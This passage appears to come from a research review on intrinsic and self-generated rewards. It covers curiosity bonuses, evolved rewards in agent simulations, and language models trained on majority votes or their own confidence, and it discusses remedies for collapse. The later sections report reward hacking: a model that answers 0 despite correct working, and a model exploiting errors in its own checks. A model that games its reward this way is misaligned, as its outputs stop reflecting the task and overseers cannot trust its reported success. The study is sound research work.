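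In their version of Mountain Car, one action froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table shows what percentage of the car's possible states, grouped into 100 bins, each agent visited.

| Source of the bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
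| Prediction error minus expected noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Prediction error on learned features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Adding noise reduced the learning-progress agent's exploration the least, but several other agents explored more without noise. In the noisy version, the learning-progress agent also explored more than the disagreement agent, though this lead is uncertain because each agent was run only five times.

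The agent that subtracted expected noise had done better in a different experiment. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested it in a grid where one action filled about half of the next observation with random values. The noise greatly reduced the number of states that an ordinary curious agent visited but hardly affected the agent that subtracted expected noise. An agent's resistance to one kind of noise is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another.

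Hou and colleagues also tested agents that had a task reward, using Atari games with and without an action that showed random photographs. The learning-progress agent scored highest in four of six comparisons, and adding the photographs lowered its Space Invaders score by only 3.9 per cent. The method that scored highest in that game without the photographs lost its entire score when they were added. But learning progress doesn't protect the task the way a potential-based bonus does. If the action showed a long series of lessons on something irrelevant instead, the agent could keep learning from them and neglect the goal.

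### When maximising the bonus does not produce exploration

An agent may explore badly even if it maximises its bonus perfectly and has no task to neglect. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this with a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display switched off. Play keeps the display on, and the agent already knows the rule by which it shows digits that the agent controls and colours that are random. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode.

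Inspection is the better way to explore. An agent that inspects hears the same alarm as one that plays, and it knows the rule, so it can simulate what the display would have shown. Playing doesn't let the agent work out what inspection would have revealed, because the alarm may still ring after any period of silence.

Yet several common rewards favour play:

- **Counts.** The agent earns 1/√n the nth time it sees a particular signal. Seeing one signal 100 times earns about 19 in total, while seeing it 50 times and two others 25 times each earns about 30. The display provides this variety, so the best policy skips inspection in any run of at least 64 steps.
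- **Surprise.** The random colours remain unpredictable, so the best policy skips inspection at every discount factor between 0 and 1.
- **Empowerment.** The agent can control the digits only while the display is on. This is worth one bit at every other step, and inspection would give it up.

Information gain, the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in, does better. Inspection earns more than playing for any fixed number of steps and at any discount factor below 1. But without a time limit or discounting, both choices earn exactly 2 bits, because the agent that plays eventually hears the alarm or becomes almost certain that it will never ring.

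Some other measures of changing belief favour inspection here but fail in a second example. They give more reward for learning three facts one at a time than for learning the same three and a fourth all at once, because the separate changes add up to a larger total.

Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain always ranks better exploration higher if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability. This is mildly encouraging for learning progress, because Hou and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, their bonus is zero exactly when information gain is zero. Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that works for any set of worlds, but no algorithm can calculate it in every case. Their theorems apply to perfect maximisers, so an agent that is still learning might inspect the alarm by chance.

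### Fading the bonus

The simplest remedy is to reduce the bonus's weight, w, to zero during training. Forbes and colleagues describe a method that does this and so leaves the best policy for the task unchanged in the end, but they object that the agent also loses the bonus's help. In the television example, the screen is worth 10 at full weight and a goal ten steps away is worth about 0.91, so going to the goal becomes the better policy once the weight falls below about 9 per cent of its original value.

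The agent still has to discover this, and it can't learn from a reward it never collects. The DoorKey agent without a bonus failed to learn the task in 10 million steps, so an agent that loses its bonus too early could also fail to learn it.

Theory gives some reason to expect the effects of a potential-based bonus to be temporary. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, such a bonus has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is. A misleading bonus is then like a bad first guess, which the agent can correct if it explores enough. An ordinary curiosity bonus, however, can keep misleading the agent for as long as the agent receives it.

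The television experiments show that an agent can increase its total reward without making progress on its task. They don't show a lasting change of aim, because the agents were still receiving the bonus while they watched. To test for a lasting change, an experimenter would have to switch off the bonus and keep the task reward.

The limited evidence suggests that behaviour learned from curiosity is easy to replace. The agent in Montezuma's Revenge stopped repeating useful actions once they were familiar. Earlier experiments that Burda and colleagues cite found that agents first trained on curiosity alone learned a new task much faster once they received a reward for it, though those agents had not spent their early training in front of a noisy television.

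## Simulations in which evolution supplies the reward

A designer who adds a curiosity bonus is guessing that it will help. Simulated evolution can test many different rewards at once. Agents are born with different rewards, and those whose rewards lead them to survive and reproduce leave more offspring with similar rewards. Evolution therefore shapes what agents learn, but it gives them no feedback during their lives. An agent's senses carry only indirect information about how well it is doing, and *Learning and evolution* suggests that evolution may turn this information into "self-generated reinforcement signals".

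### An inherited evaluation

Ackley and Littman (1991), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, built a grid world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent has two small neural networks. The evaluation network takes in what the agent senses and produces a number for how good its situation is. The agent inherits this network, and its weights never change during life. The action network chooses the agent's moves. The agent inherits its starting weights too, but learning then changes them, using the reward

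reward = evaluation now − evaluation one step earlier

Suppose the evaluation rises from 0.4 to 0.6 as an agent steps towards a plant. The reward is the increase, +0.2, and learning makes that step more likely next time. An agent whose evaluation network rated plants as bad would learn to avoid them and would probably starve before passing the network on.

The original paper reported few of its settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt its simulated world and ran 4,000 populations of each kind in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. A run ended when every agent had died or after 2,000 steps.

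| Population | Average survival in steps | Still alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Neither (fixed networks) | 905 | 3.3% |
| Random walk | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

As in the original, populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest, and learning alone beat evolution alone. But adding evolution to learning extended survival by only about 60 steps, so these runs are weak evidence that selection had built a useful reward. Two thousand steps may be too few for selection to do so, although this doesn't explain why evolution alone did worse than a random walk. The form of the policy mattered at least as much. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules, agents that only learned survived for 1,149 steps on average, longer than neural agents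 that both learned and evolved.

Rewarding changes in an evaluation resembles a potential-based bonus, because the changes add up to zero when the agent returns to where it started, so it gains no total reward by going around a loop. The rule-list agents lack this protection because their learning rule uses only the sign of each change. If a loop contains three small rises and one large fall, learning strengthens three of its moves and weakens one.

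### How a bad preference can stay hidden

Two slower effects appeared in Ackley and Littman's longest runs, which lasted millions of steps. One was the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that agents at first had to learn, such as approaching plants, gradually became innate through ordinary selection. The other was shielding, in which agents born with good habits no longer needed a good evaluation network to learn them, so mutations could spoil the network with little effect on survival.

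The preference deteriorated only after it was no longer needed, so shielding is not quite a case of a preference outlasting its usefulness. Shielding also probably depends on agents having short lives. Suppose agents are born avoiding carnivores, and a mutation makes their evaluation networks rate being near a carnivore as good. Every escape then lowers the evaluation, so learning weakens the habit of escaping. An agent that meets few carnivores before it reproduces will keep most of the habit, and selection will hardly act on the mutation. An agent that lived ten times as long might lose the habit altogether. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's runs were too short to test for shielding.

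### Why fitness can be a poor reward

If evolution favours survival and reproduction, it might seem best for an agent's reward to be its evolutionary fitness. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, explain why it often is not. Let F(h) be the fitness that results from a life history h. For a given kind of learner and a given range of environments, the optimal reward is

r* = the reward r for which the average of F(h) is highest

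where h is the history of an agent that learns from r. The agent itself maximises r and need not know anything about F.

The reward r could be fitness itself. If an agent always found the best policy for its reward, no other choice of r could do better, because the agent would already be maximising fitness. A real learner has limited time, memory and knowledge, so a different reward may lead it to higher fitness.

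In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness is the number of steps on which it is not hungry, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Singh and colleagues searched through rewards that depended on the agent's hunger and thirst. The best rewards were higher when the agent was not thirsty, although thirst affects fitness only by preventing the agent from eating. Agents with these rewards achieved higher fitness than agents rewarded only for satisfying hunger.

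A rough calculation shows why. Suppose thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step after a drink, and an agent that has learned nothing takes 30 steps to wander from the water to the food. Its chance of reaching the food while it can still eat is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, so a reward for eating alone would teach it very little at first. A reward for relieving thirst comes with every drink, so the agent soon learns to find water and then has many more chances to come across the food while it can eat.

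In this case, the gap between the agent's reward and its teacher's goal makes up for a weakness in the learner. The agent does better by the teacher's measure because of the gap, so it isn't a fault.

### When the difference does harm

Unlike a potential-based bonus, a reward for relieving thirst can change which policy is best. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each meal and 0.5 for each step without thirst. It can stay at the water and drink at every step, or walk to the food, eat at every step until it is thirsty, and walk back. If it gets thirsty before it reaches the food, it turns back immediately.

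| Distance to food | Steps per trip | Meals per trip | Reward per step, making trips | Reward per step, staying at the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 15.1 | 5.9 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 10 steps | 17.5 | 3.5 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

With food five steps away, the thirst reward does no harm, and evolution could well have selected it. If the food moves to ten steps away, the best policy under the same reward is to stay at the water and never eat. An agent that had stopped learning before the move, and could still find the food, would keep making trips and eat about one meal every five steps. An agent that kept learning could lose the behaviour that made it fit, so here further learning causes the drift.

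In a simulation by Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), learning worked against evolution even though the environment did not change. The agents' reward was based on energy, which seems a sensible guide to survival, but they lost interest in mating, presumably because it used energy and returned none. The reward left out reproduction, so learning removed a behaviour that fitness depends on. Adding a separate reward that was always positive for mating solved the problem.

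Learning also helped in these simulations by keeping poorly adapted agents alive where evolution alone led to extinction. But Griffioen and colleagues found that this hid the agents' bad innate behaviour from selection. In Ackley and Littman's world, good innate behaviour had hidden a bad reward in a similar way.

### Rewards that change from mother to offspring

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, studied populations whose rewards change from one generation to the next. The agents, called Ents, live in a simulated ecosystem where they eat plants, reproduce and pick up coins. At the start, the main parts of their reward are

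reward = 0.3 × food eaten + 1 × offspring + 0.3 × coins − 1 × pain

with smaller rewards for exchanging goods and skills. "Pain" includes injury and early death, and its weight is the only one that never changes. All the Ents share one policy, which keeps learning throughout their lives.

Each Ent inherits its mother's weights and an expectation of how much reward of each kind it should have collected by a given age. When the Ent becomes a mother, an algorithm called RULE compares the reward she has collected with these expectations. If she has collected more reward from coins than expected, her offspring inherit a slightly larger coin weight and a higher expectation. If she has collected less, they inherit a slightly smaller weight and a lower expectation. The size of the adjustment is fixed, however large the difference.

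By itself, this rule would only encourage offspring to behave like their mothers. It improves the reward because Ents that behave in useful ways have more offspring, so their adjustments become more common. A mother's experience directly affects the reward she passes on, whereas in Ackley and Littman's scheme only mutation and selection change the evaluation network.

The coins are useless, but collecting them takes time and energy. With a fixed policy, populations were unharmed when up to 30 coins appeared every ten seconds, and always died out at 50 or more. Bailey then raised the supply steadily from 10 coins to 107 over 10,000 seconds in a slow version of the test, and to 150 in a fast one. The supply kept rising until the run ended at 20,000 seconds or the population died out. Each result in the table comes from 10 or 12 runs.

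| What could change | Survived slow increase | Survived fast increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Genes | 0% | 0% |
| Policy | 0% | 0% |
| Policy and genes | 0% | 0% |
| Policy and reward | 80% | 83% |
| Policy, reward and genes | 75% | 0% |

The genes here control the Ents' bodies, such as size and lifespan, not their reward weights. Learning with a fixed reward postponed the collapse in the slow test from about 6,200 seconds to 10,000 but never prevented it. In surviving populations with changeable rewards and fixed genes, the coin weight fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04, while the weights for food and offspring stayed near their starting values. These Ents still picked up nearby coins but did not give up food or a chance to mate for them.

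A harmless reward thus became fatal when the environment changed, and altering the reward usually saved the population. But the collapses may reflect a failure of learning as well as a bad reward. Bailey points out that Ents could have earned more under the original reward by collecting fewer coins, since they would have lived longer, eaten more and had more offspring. They died out before learning to do so.

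### Adapting to a new environment

In another experiment, Bailey made each coin give an Ent energy and a better chance of reproducing. The weight on these "vitamins" rose from 0.3 to its maximum of 1 in about 4,000 seconds when the benefit was strong and 8,000 when it was weaker. Ents that had never encountered vitamins and started with a weight of almost zero also came to value them, whereas Ents introduced to ordinary coins in the same way ignored them.

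As the vitamin weight rose, the food weight fell to 0.13 with strong vitamins and 0.04 with weak ones, and the Ents ate much less ordinary food. All 12 populations survived, so the change was a success by the experiment's measure. It would probably have left the Ents vulnerable if the vitamins had run out, but Bailey did not test this.

When the coins were mildly poisonous and their supply rose slowly, the coin weight fell almost to zero and 75 per cent of populations survived. None survived when the poison was stronger and the supply rose faster. These results fit Bailey's description of a race between harm and adaptation, but the two tests differed in both poison strength and rate of increase, so they can't show how much each contributed.

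Populations had more trouble surviving when their genes could change as well as their rewards, and all of them died out in the fast coin test. Bailey suggests that random variation in the Ents' bodies did more harm than good before selection had time to act. In the slow test, evolution eventually produced very large populations of small, short-lived Ents, which together collected nearly all the coins without dying out.

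An Ent's behaviour influences the reward weights that its offspring will learn from, so the population could in principle have inflated its own rewards. Bailey looked for this in a stable environment and found no systematic rise in the weights. The need to survive may have prevented it, because spending more time on one rewarded activity leaves less for others. Survival is an external check on the rewards in these simulations, since changing the weights cannot bring back a population that has starved.

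### From populations to gradient descent

Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in the direction that most improves its training score. The Ents' shared policy learned this way, so the experiments are evidence of what can happen when such a learner has a fixed internal reward and its surroundings change. They are weaker evidence of how its reward might be corrected. In Bailey's experiments, the correction came from differences between thousands of individuals, many of which died without offspring. A single model that keeps learning from its own reward has no relatives with different rewards to replace it. A developer could train many versions and keep the best, but would be selecting for whatever the tests measured, which may also be a proxy.

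These simulations also can't show whether gradient descent would create an internal reward. Ackley and Littman gave their agents an evaluation network and connected it to learning, and Bailey chose the list of things that could be rewarded. Training a policy on a teacher's reward changes how the policy acts, but might not produce a separate evaluation that could later guide learning.

The simulations also don't test whether a new aim would persist after the original reward returned. When the Ents lost interest in coins, their reward for coins had fallen too, so their policy may have been following its current reward. A better test would take Ents that had come to depend on vitamins, remove the vitamins and restore the original reward weights.

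## Language models rewarded for agreement or confidence

A language model rewarded for agreement among its own answers, or for its confidence in them, lacks the check that survival placed on rewards in Bailey's simulations. Its reward depends only on its own outputs, so it can earn the full reward while giving wrong answers.

Researchers use these rewards because correct answers to maths and science problems are expensive to collect and become harder to find as models approach expert level.

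### Rewards for agreement

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained models by majority vote, using 32 attempts at each maths problem. With the most common final answer as the label, the reward for an attempt y is

r(y) = 1 if its final answer matches the label, and 0 otherwise

A typical training algorithm subtracts the average reward for attempts at the same problem from each attempt's reward. If five of eight attempts agree, the average is 0.625, so those five count as +0.375 each and the other three as −0.625 each. Training makes the five more likely and the three less likely. When all eight agree, every attempt counts as 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

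A model can learn from a majority vote among its own answers because the vote is often more accurate than a single attempt. He et al. tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, on 30 problems from AIME, an American school competition. The most common answer was right 33 per cent of the time when the model gave two answers and 51 per cent when it gave 1,024. A model that learned to give its majority answer at the first attempt would therefore improve.

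### Rewards for confidence

A confidence reward doesn't need a vote. Before a language model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. He and colleagues compared four rewards based on these probabilities. For an answer of n tokens, they are

Probability = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Average log-probability = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/n

Negative entropy = −(H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ)/n

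Self-certainty = (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ)/n

Here p is the probability of the token the model wrote. H is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which measures the model's uncertainty. If only two tokens are possible, the entropy is 1 bit when they are equally likely and about 0.47 bits when one has a probability of 0.9. D is the KL divergence between equal probabilities for all tokens and the model's probabilities.

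All four rewards tend to rise as the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens, and none of them depends on whether the answer is right.

### How sharpening works

He and colleagues worked out what repeated training by majority vote does to a model. In their analysis, each update maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the current policy

The second term is a penalty for changing the policy, and β sets its size. If the label stays fixed during the update, the best new policy gives each attempt y the probability

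π′(y) = π(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π is the current policy and Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An attempt that matches the label has a reward of 1, so the update multiplies its probability by e^(1/β) before rescaling. Any other attempt has a reward of 0, and e⁰ is 1, so only the rescaling affects it.

Let p be the probability of the majority answer before the update and p′ its probability afterwards. Then

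p′ = p × e^(1/β) / Z and 1 − p′ = (1 − p) / Z

Dividing the first equation by the second removes Z:

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

Each full update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), which is about 2.72 when β = 1. The table shows what happens to a majority answer that starts with a probability of 0.40. The last column applies if that answer is wrong and the correct answer starts at 0.30.

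| Full updates | Odds of majority answer | Probability of majority answer | Probability of right answer, if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 4.93 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 13.39 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The calculation does not use the correct answer. If the majority answer is right, the model's accuracy on this problem rises from 40 to 93 per cent, and if it is wrong, accuracy falls from 30 to 3 per cent. Training makes the model more certain of answers it already favours, an effect called sharpening.

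He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 1 if the majority never changes and every update makes at least some minimum progress. They only sketch a similar proof for most of the confidence rewards, and self-certainty needs a separate argument.

The proof also uses a penalty that measures distance from the policy just before each update. If the penalty measured distance from the original model instead, the probability in the example would stop at 0.64. Many real systems do use the original model, but their β is so small that the formula still allows almost complete certainty. When He and colleagues added a penalty with a β of 0.005, which makes the factor e²⁰⁰, it delayed the fall in performance by only about 40 steps.

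In practice, each update moves the policy only part of the way to the best new one. He et al. measured this on four problems, using 1,024 attempts at each step. On one problem, the majority answer stayed the same throughout, and its share of the attempts rose from 12.7 per cent at the first step to 15.5 per cent at the second, 39.4 per cent at the tenth and 99.8 per cent at the fiftieth.

The majority is less stable with fewer attempts. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied questions on which two answers start nearly tied. Chance in the first few votes can put the runner-up ahead, and training then widens its lead. In one simulated example with eight votes per step, the runner-up won 30 per cent of the time.

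In the simplest version of their theory, the runner-up wins if a normally distributed random error exceeds the initial gap between the two answers. The typical size of this error grows with the square root of the learning step. If the gap equals one standard deviation of the error, the runner-up wins about 16 per cent of the time. Quadrupling the learning step doubles the error's typical size and raises the runner-up's chance of winning to about 31 per cent.

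Once an answer becomes highly probable, it seems to remain the most probable. Hwang and colleagues counted a question as decided when one answer reached a probability of 95 per cent. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later switched to another answer.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the period in which a right answer that began as a minority disappears. The table shows that recovery would be hard because, once the right answer's probability has fallen to about 0.03, only about a quarter of groups of eight attempts contain it. Even if a teacher's reward returned at that point, training could strengthen the right answer only in those groups.

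### Early gains and later collapse

Early in training, rewards for agreement often work well. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. In all three cases, the model's peak accuracy was about double its accuracy before training. On two of the sets, training with majority votes worked about as well as training with correct answers. In *CoRE*, Mehrish (2026) found that majority-vote training on the test questions themselves raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points across seven models and five benchmarks.

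Shafayat and colleagues' third set, DAPO, contains about 17,400 mostly harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did in training on correct answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly three-quarters of the level that training eventually reached with correct answers, and then fell sharply. As it fell, the reward for agreement and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. This is collapse, in which true performance falls while the self-generated reward stays high or keeps rising. After 1,200 steps, the model gave the answer 1 to every problem and surrounded it with incoherent text. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

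He and colleagues compared majority voting with the four confidence rewards on a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, after tuning the training settings for each reward.

| Reward | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Gradual decline |
| Probability | Answers became too short |
| Average log-probability | Answers became repetitive |
| Negative entropy | Answers became repetitive |

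The formulas explain the last three results. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, the total probability is 0.35 for a 10-token answer and 0.00003 for a 100-token answer. The probability reward therefore favours short answers.

Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes the advantage of short answers but rewards padding. An answer of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each has an average log-probability of −0.36. Repeated text is easy to predict, so 300 further tokens might have a probability of 0.99 each. Adding them raises the average to −0.10 without improving the answer. He and colleagues suggest that averaging would probably reduce the bias towards short answers, but their results show that it can lead to repetition instead.

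Changing the settings mostly affected how soon performance fell. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts per problem and within 220 steps with 16. With eight or fewer, it remained stable for a full pass through the problems. Even with the most stable combination of settings, it collapsed around step 1,000, after about four passes. Using a larger model did not help in these tests, as a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model became unstable sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

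He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using average log-probability as the reward. In 22 of the 25 runs, training only strengthened the model's existing preference, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. In the two runs that improved, the most confident attempt was usually right, so rewarding confidence favored the right answer.

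### One answer to every question

Sharpening explains why a model gets stuck on one answer to a question, but not why it would give the same answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a constant answer earns the highest possible reward, because every attempt then agrees. But a model would earn the same reward by giving a different answer to each question, as long as it repeated that answer on every attempt, so something other than the reward must make the constant answer easier to learn.

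Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes it to the parameters that problems share. In Ding's model, each problem has two possible answers and a score

z = u + λv

The sign of z determines which answer the model favours. Each problem has its own u, but all problems share v, and λ sets how strongly v affects them. For example, v might be a general preference for a certain number.

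If chance pushes v slightly towards one answer, the model gives that answer a little more often to every problem. The majority votes then push v further in the same direction. At the same time, the model grows more certain of its separate answer to each problem, which eventually makes the shared preference too weak to change any of them. With N problems, each u receives only 1/N of the training signal, while v receives a signal from all of them. More problems therefore slow down the separate learning and give the shared preference more time to grow. The model collapses when N exceeds about

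ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the size of the initial push and G is smaller when the model is more certain at the start. In simulations with three votes per problem, collapse began when λ²NG reached about 2.6. If the model initially gives its favoured answer to each problem 62 per cent of the time, G is about 0.51. With λ at 0.3, the critical number is then about 56 problems, and halving λ raises it to about 225. If the favoured answers start above 79 per cent, a small shared push dies away however many problems there are.

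This fits an experiment in which He and colleagues changed only the number of training problems. Each run lasted 600 steps of 32 problems each. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the tests on 32 and 512 problems with three random seeds and got the same result each time. In the smallest set, the model saw each problem 600 times, which gave it plenty of time to settle on a separate answer for each, compared with about 38 times in the set of 512.

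Ding also trained a small language-model network by majority vote. Removing the shared preference prevented this kind of collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although predictions based on the network before training underestimated how often it would collapse.

Wrong labels can also contribute to collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the accuracy of majority-vote labels fell steadily before performance dropped sharply, and that performance remained stable when the researchers left out the wrong labels. But wrong labels alone are not enough to cause collapse, since He and colleagues' model also remained stable on 32 problems for which almost all the labels were wrong.

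### A new goal or a degenerate policy?

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warned that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every maths problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, observed this behaviour in Qwen2.5-3B after training it on science questions. At step 846, the model's working contained the right answers to a question about preparing a sugar solution (68.4 grams of sugar) and one about the maximum speed of a wheel (a formula). It gave 0 as its final answer to both and received the full reward.

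The reward clearly no longer tracked performance on the task, but whether the model had a new goal is less clear. It may have aimed for agreement, choosing 0 because its other attempts would probably choose 0 too. Or it may have learned a habit of ending every answer with 0. Either would produce the answers that Rahman and colleagues recorded.

A habit is a simpler explanation than a new goal. Ding's model consists of a few scores and a shared preference. Nothing in it could represent agreement as an aim, yet it still collapses to one answer. A constant answer is therefore weak evidence of a new goal, as are the loops that Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent learned to walk.

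To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter could switch off learning and give the model new questions for which 0 is not a possible answer. The prompt could state that most other attempts had chosen a certain wrong answer. A model that aimed at agreement would tend to choose that answer even when its own working led to a different one, while a model with only a habit would not be expected to. The experimenter would also have to run the same test on the model from before training, since language models may defer to a majority even without that training.

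It is also unclear how long the constant answer would last if the original reward were restored. Suppose a program now rewards only correct answers, and the model answers 0 in all eight attempts at a question. The attempts all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them and could keep answering 0 because it rarely tries anything else.

Training on a few worked solutions with the right final answers would avoid this problem. Rahman and colleagues' model could perhaps recover quickly, because its working still led to the right answers and only the last step had gone wrong. Shafayat and colleagues' model probably had more to relearn, because it no longer wrote coherent working. Neither group tested whether its model could recover.

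### Keeping the gains without the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy is near its peak. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 per cent of the DAPO problems, with their correct answers, and stopped when accuracy on these was highest. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so a small set of problems with known answers was enough to keep most of the gains.

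Another remedy is to keep the labels fixed. Shafayat and colleagues labeled each problem once, by a vote among the original model's answers, and used those labels throughout training. Performance roughly matched the peak reached with changing labels, and training was much more stable. Some of the fixed labels were wrong, but training could no longer make them worse.

Fixed labels are not always safe, though. In an extreme test, He and colleagues collected eight attempts at each of 1,024 problems, then updated the model 1,024 times using only those attempts and their original rewards. The reward for agreement reached its maximum, but accuracy on three competition tests fell to zero. Shafayat and colleagues' model kept producing new attempts as it trained, which may explain why their results differed.

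Training on easier problems also helps. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the easiest third of DAPO, and it did not collapse in three passes and reached about the same accuracy as a model trained with correct answers on the whole set. They could choose these problems without knowing the right answers by picking those on which the original model's attempts agreed most often. The reward soon reached about 0.9, leaving little for the model to learn from, so using easier problems may have delayed collapse instead of removing its cause.

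Designers can also reward variety. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) examines a bonus for rare answers in GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven of eight attempts agree, the one that differs gets a score of −2.6, and if 63 of 64 agree, it gets −7.9. The pressure against an answer therefore grows as the answer becomes rarer. A fixed bonus prevented collapse when the researchers added it before the division but not after, likely because the division magnifies a bonus already included in the reward.

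Ding tested a bonus for giving varied answers across a batch of problems. The bonus stopped the network from favouring one answer overall, but the network then collapsed in another way that was also unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell.

Zhang and colleagues based the reward on the working as well as the final answer. Their method collects the different final answers to a problem and checks, after each step of an attempt, to which of them the model assigns the highest probability. An attempt earns more if its steps lead consistently to its own final answer. After this training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2 per cent on a standard maths test, compared with 65.4 per cent for the untrained model given worked examples. It also did better than two versions trained on correct answers.

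This method would probably have given a low reward to an attempt whose working led to 68.4 grams but whose final answer was 0, as long as some other attempts still answered 68.4. Once every attempt ended in 0, the method would have had no other answer to compare with 0. Zhang and colleagues add a curiosity bonus partly to keep the answers varied.

Preparation before reinforcement learning may matter more than the choice of reward. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, majority voting gave lasting gains only for a model with extra training in maths, and self-certainty led to collapse in every case. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B, a general model from Meta, on worked solutions to 43,500 maths problems before reinforcement learning, and majority voting improved its accuracy. When they used the same problems without the detailed reasoning, majority voting brought no substantial improvement.

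### Small datasets and wrong labels

Collapse depends on the number of problems, so training by majority vote is safer on a small set. One use is test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the correct answers. He et al. trained a model this way on 40 competition problems. Its accuracy rose and then stayed level, and it also improved on a different competition.

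A model trained on its own majority votes can become more accurate than those votes. After test-time training on the 30 AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right in 68 per cent of single attempts, compared with 51 per cent for the original model's majority vote. If training had only made the model give its original majority answer to each problem more often, accuracy could only have reached about 51 per cent, so the model had probably learned something from one problem that helped with others. Shafayat and colleagues found smaller gains when they compared majority votes before and after such training.

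Training on wrong labels can still help a model with other problems. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the model's most confident attempts were mostly wrong and trained on them one at a time. Each time, the model learned to solve the same two other problems, which it had previously got wrong. Those two had also improved when the model trained on them directly, so its confident attempts at them were already mostly right. Sharpening can therefore carry over to other problems, but these two may not be typical.

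In a broader test with a similar result, He et al. trained a model on 32 problems, almost all of which had wrong majority answers. After 100 steps, every label was wrong, but the model had not collapsed and its accuracy on two competition tests had improved.

Rahman and colleagues deliberately replaced correct labels with wrong ones, and Qwen models still improved in maths and science when up to 70 per cent of the labels were wrong. An earlier study that He and colleagues cite attributes the first gains from confidence rewards to learning the right output format. Some of the early improvement may therefore come from abilities the model already had, which many different rewards can bring out. If so, early gains that match those from training on correct answers are weak evidence that rewarding agreement can replace rewarding correctness for long.

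### Checks tied to outside computation

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. For some tasks, a computer can supply that evidence without a human or a known correct answer, for example by running a program against tests or checking a proposed integral numerically at a few points. The result doesn't depend on the model's confidence, though a test can still miss part of what the task requires.

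He and colleagues tried an intermediate approach with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A solution can take a long search to find but only simple arithmetic to check. The model proposed solutions, checked them by following written instructions, and was rewarded according to its own verdicts. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit mistakes in its own checking. Their accuracy then partly recovered, while the true success rate kept rising. The model did much better than one rewarded for average log-probability.

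He and colleagues classify this as an external reward, but the model still had to do the checking. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned from only one of two versions of the instructions. The same model with extra training in following instructions learned from both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60 per cent to more than 80 per cent. The benefit of an easily checked task therefore depended on how reliably the model did the checking.

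## Language models that grade their own work

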